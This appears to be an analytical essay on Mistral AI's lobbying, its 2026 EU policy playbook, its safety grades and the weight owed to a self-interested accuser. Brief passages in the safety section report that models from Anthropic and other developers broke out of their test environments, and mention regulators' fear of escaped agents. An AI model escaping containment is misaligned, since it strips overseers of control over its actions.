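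The French state has an indirect stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, and Luxembourg invested in September. Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, was a founding shareholder. In November an interviewer suggested that Mistral was Macron's personal project. Mensch denied it and said Macron had helped the company just as the American president promotes American technology, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026). The comparison is fair, but in making it Mensch conceded that Mistral benefits from political support.

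Some of Mistral's private investors have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Neither investor necessarily influences what Mensch says about regulation, but he would have to justify himself to them if he said Mistral should slow down.

Mensch said in November that Mistral is also preparing for a stock market listing, though not in 2026. Any suspicion that Amodei writes essays to please future shareholders therefore applies to Mensch too.

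### How different rules would affect Mistral

A slowdown that applied to Mistral would undermine the case for its valuation. Much of the €3 billion is for research and computing power to train stronger models, and investors would be funding work that Mistral was not allowed to complete.

A licensing requirement would delay Mistral's releases. Suppose ML4 would remain the best open-weight model outside China for eight months, and a regulator took three months to approve it. Mistral would lose more than a third of the time it could claim that lead. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could publish their weights without approval from any Western regulator, and European companies could download them.

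The effect of a limit on open models on Mistral would depend on what the limit prohibited. If Mistral could no longer publish its most capable models, it would lose publicity and the goodwill of programmers, but it might still be able to deliver a private copy to a bank. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be much worse for Mistral, because its customers pay for a copy that nobody else can switch off. A regulator worried about escaped agents might not want them to have one.

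A slowdown that applied only to the leading American AI companies would have the opposite effect, because European buyers would find it easier to choose independence if they gave up less quality.

If Mistral cared only about its own advantage, it should have welcomed a slowdown of this kind and asked for an exemption in writing. It did not, which is some evidence that Mensch sincerely dislikes the idea. But asking would have been embarrassing, because Mistral would have had to say that its models were not good enough to be dangerous. It describes itself as "a frontier AI company" and had just raised €3 billion on the promise of frontier research.

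### Lobbying from 2023 to early 2026

Mistral's first big political campaign was against parts of the AI Act in late 2023, when the company was only a few months old. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mensch and O, who both held shares in Mistral, were members of the committee that advised the French government on AI at the time. Mistral would presumably call it capture if two Anthropic shareholders advised the White House on a law that Anthropic was lobbying against.

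In *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, the economist Rémi Bourgeot writes that the concessions the French and German governments won mainly concerned open-source models. In February 2024, about two months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral announced that its new best model would be closed and that Microsoft would distribute it and take a stake in the company. Bourgeot thought Mistral had probably been considering this while it campaigned for open models.

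Mistral gained less from the exemption than one might expect, because its closed models could not use it and its largest open ones lose most of it because of their size. Bourgeot pointed out that the exemption could even help new open-source developers compete with Mistral. He also worried that the Act might end up serving the largest technology companies, which have the resources to navigate it. Mistral later made a similar complaint, although Bourgeot raised his while criticising Mistral.

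In July 2025, Mensch and dozens of other European executives signed an open letter asking the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, which is a Mistral customer, and ASML, which led Mistral's funding round two months later. A week after the letter, Mistral said it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models.

Asking for a delay is consistent with promising to comply if the request fails. The pause would also have covered OpenAI and Google, so it was not designed to favour Mistral. By signing the code, Mistral accepted more scrutiny than Meta did. Judging by its record up to this point, Mistral wanted less regulation for nearly everyone, which is self-interested but different from what it accuses the Americans of.

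By 2026 Mistral was also interested in rules for its competitors. On 24 February Mensch met Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, mainly to discuss competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest technology companies. According to Comte and Crofts (2026), the official record includes the phrase "competing with hyperscalers", meaning large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mensch warned that developers also need enough electricity and good data to compete.

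The Commission was already investigating whether to extend that law to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. There is no record that Mensch asked for this, but Mistral rents out computing power and would gain from it. He had a reasonable case on electricity, at least, since the French competition authority had warned in December 2025 that access to energy could become a barrier to entry, especially for smaller companies.

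### The April 2026 playbook

Many of Mistral AI's requests in *European AI: A playbook to own it* would help almost any young European company. They include work visas within 15 working days, 500 jointly funded doctorates a year and common rules for employee shares. Mistral also wants public bodies to stop requiring bidders to have a large turnover, which would let more companies compete for contracts.

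Other requests openly favour European suppliers. Mistral asked for a "targeted European preference mechanism in public procurement for strategic sectors" that would cover AI among other technologies. To qualify, a supplier would need to have its seat and substantial operations in the EU and be under European control. Public bodies could buy from other suppliers if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent, or if their systems had to work together. Mistral also wrote that "EU institutions should rely on European AI solutions for internal operations" and that they should justify any exceptions.

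For general-purpose language models, this would be close to a preference for Mistral. Bloomberg reported in January 2025, in a profile carried by Fortune, that well-funded German and British startups had faltered or stopped making major models. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a Mistral board member, said the company was "even more alone in Europe than it was before". Europe has other good AI companies, such as Black Forest Labs, but an official who needed a powerful language model from a European supplier would have few choices. The preference would also exclude a Canadian-controlled company such as Cohere, whose chief executive had complained about an American cartel two days before Mistral's statement.

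The definition of European control also suits Mistral. It depends on who can make a company's strategic decisions, not on where its money comes from, so Mistral would presumably qualify despite its Korean and American investors. A limit on foreign capital might have excluded it.

The June export controls give Mistral a serious public reason for the preference, but the preference is broader than that reason requires. A ministry afraid of losing access to a model could instead require a working copy under its own control, whoever made the model. An American company willing to hand over its weights could then bid, and Mistral would still have an advantage because it already sells models that way.

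Mistral's requests on computing power go further. It wants companies that train models in the EU above an unspecified compute threshold to do so "exclusively on EU-established cloud and compute infrastructure", particularly for the public sector and critical uses. It also wants a 20% tax credit for businesses that adopt certified European infrastructure, and 30% for small ones. If the 20% credit applied to the whole bill, a European supplier could charge €1.25 million and still match an American supplier's €1 million price after tax. For small businesses, it could charge about €1.43 million.

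Mistral sells computing power, so it would receive some of that money. It also wants public buyers of such infrastructure to favour "Open-source or dual-licensed models", which would count against closed models like Claude even if Anthropic ran them in Europe. Public support would go only to data centres that can supply at least 100 kilowatts to each rack of computers, far more than traditional ones can. There is a technical reason for this figure, because training large models requires dense computing, but it would disadvantage some older European data centres as well as American companies.

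One of Mistral's less conspicuous requests is that every AI provider active in the EU with "annual revenues exceeding €500 million" submit independently checked studies of its systems' environmental impact before it can win public contracts. As of April, Mistral's last reported revenue was about €340 million a year, so the threshold would have exempted it while covering its large American competitors. Mistral had already published a study of this kind for Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. The studies would have to use the actual energy mix where a company runs its systems, which favours a developer in France, where most electricity is nuclear. In February Mistral also announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden, where electricity is similarly low in carbon.

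This request closely resembles Karpf's accusation that Anthropic asked governments to make its own practices compulsory for everyone else. The request may still be a good idea, because AI uses a lot of electricity and water, and companies' own figures can be misleading. If Mistral meets its revenue target, it will pass the threshold before the EU could plausibly turn the request into law. The same defences apply to Anthropic, which already published safety reports when it asked for compulsory ones.

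Mistral also proposed a levy to fund the arts, charged on the revenue of every company that offers AI models commercially in Europe. In return, developers would be "shielded from liability for training on materials accessible on the web". The proposal would treat all developers alike, though the shield would be worth more to a company that could not survive a large copyright settlement. Artists and publishers would lose a right to sue, much as AI subscribers would under a broad antitrust waiver.

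On the AI Act, Mistral asked the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose AI". The Act already has a compute threshold, so Mistral presumably wants a clearer or higher one, but it gave no number. It also wanted to make "the availability of implementing acts, standards, and guidelines a prerequisite" for applying new rules. Companies need to know what a law requires before they can obey it, but standards are often late, so this condition could delay the rules for years. It would also give developers that help write the standards a reason to be slow.

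The preference for European suppliers fits Mistral's accusation better than Anthropic's June proposal does, because Mistral openly designed it to favour some companies over others. Mistral could answer that its September complaint was about incumbents, and that governments often help challengers to increase competition. That is a good defence of opening public contracts to younger companies but a poor one of reserving them for European companies, because Mistral would be the incumbent in that smaller market.

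### Mistral's safety record

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Mistral missed that deadline. When it later signed the EU code of practice, it committed to writing such a framework for its most capable models and giving it to the European Commission. The code does not generally require developers to publish the whole document, so outsiders may know less about Mistral's precautions than regulators do.

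In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI tested two Mistral models that can read images. It reported that they were 60 times as likely to produce child sexual exploitation material as comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would study the results. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such failures, so it has an interest in finding them, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the tests.

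Mistral came last of nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It scored 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, while Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public information and what the companies provided, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. They gave Mistral a D- for sharing information and an F in the other five categories, which were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability.

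Mensch could fairly object to part of this. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its existential safety category concerns dangers that he regards as science fiction, so a low grade there may partly reflect that disagreement. A small company that publishes few documents will also rank poorly even if its engineers are careful. But his disagreement about extinction doesn't explain Mistral's F for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese developers with less reason than Mistral to satisfy Western assessors, earned a C- in that category.

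The index is only partly favourable to the companies at the top. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised that the largest developers had weakened important commitments. Anthropic received its C+ just before it disclosed break-ins by its own models, so a better grade did not mean its test environments were secure.

Mistral was not among the developers that admitted to break-ins over the summer. Careful containment could explain this, but so could less capable agents or fewer tests of their abilities. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, reads the documentation for Mistral Medium 3.5 as making whoever deploys the model responsible for safety. This fits Mensch's view that governments should regulate the uses of AI, and Mistral can't monitor copies on other people's machines. But a hospital or a small bank probably knows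 less about the model's weaknesses than the company that trained it.

Mistral's interests and record make it a weak authority on other developers' negligence until it shows outsiders more of its own precautions, but they don't make its advice about infrastructure, oversight and access rights wrong.

### How much weight to give an interested accuser

Competitors are often best placed to notice an unfair rule, because they read the text closely, know what it would cost them and have a reason to complain. In the American case about steel conduit, a maker of plastic conduit brought the complaint and won, despite its obvious commercial interest. If courts had ignored accusers with an interest in the outcome, the steel makers would have escaped liability.

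Mistral's interest matters because the company might have made the same accusation even if it were false, and an accusation is weak evidence when the accuser would probably have made it anyway. As an invented example, suppose Mistral had a 90% chance of accusing its competitors if they were designing rules to favour themselves, and an 80% chance if they were not. Someone who initially thought the charge 50% likely should then raise that only to about 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). If a disinterested expert would make the accusation 60% of the time when it was true and 10% when it was false, the expert's accusation should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

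Mistral's interests are a reason to discount only the claims that rest on its word. If Mensch produced a genuine email in which an American executive proposed a threshold to keep Mistral out, his motives for publishing it would hardly matter.

Mensch's other accusations are a reason to ask for such evidence. In July he warned businesses that developers of closed models were forcing customers to accept data retention and gaining "immense leverage" over them. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) found some basis for the complaint about data. But Mensch had offered no evidence for his most serious claim, that these developers use what they learn from customers to choose which ones to compete with. The argument also favored Mistral's own products. In November he repeated that OpenAI and Anthropic used businesses' data to compete with them, but softened the claim by saying there was "some track record of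 them doing that a little bit".

By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interests deserves more trust. On 15 September, Mistral acknowledged that agents with tools can be powerful and that careless use of them had already done damage. A company that sells agents would normally avoid drawing its customers' attention to that. The admission was not entirely against Mistral's interests, since it also sells systems for monitoring agents, but it is still more persuasive than the accusation Mistral made in the same statement.
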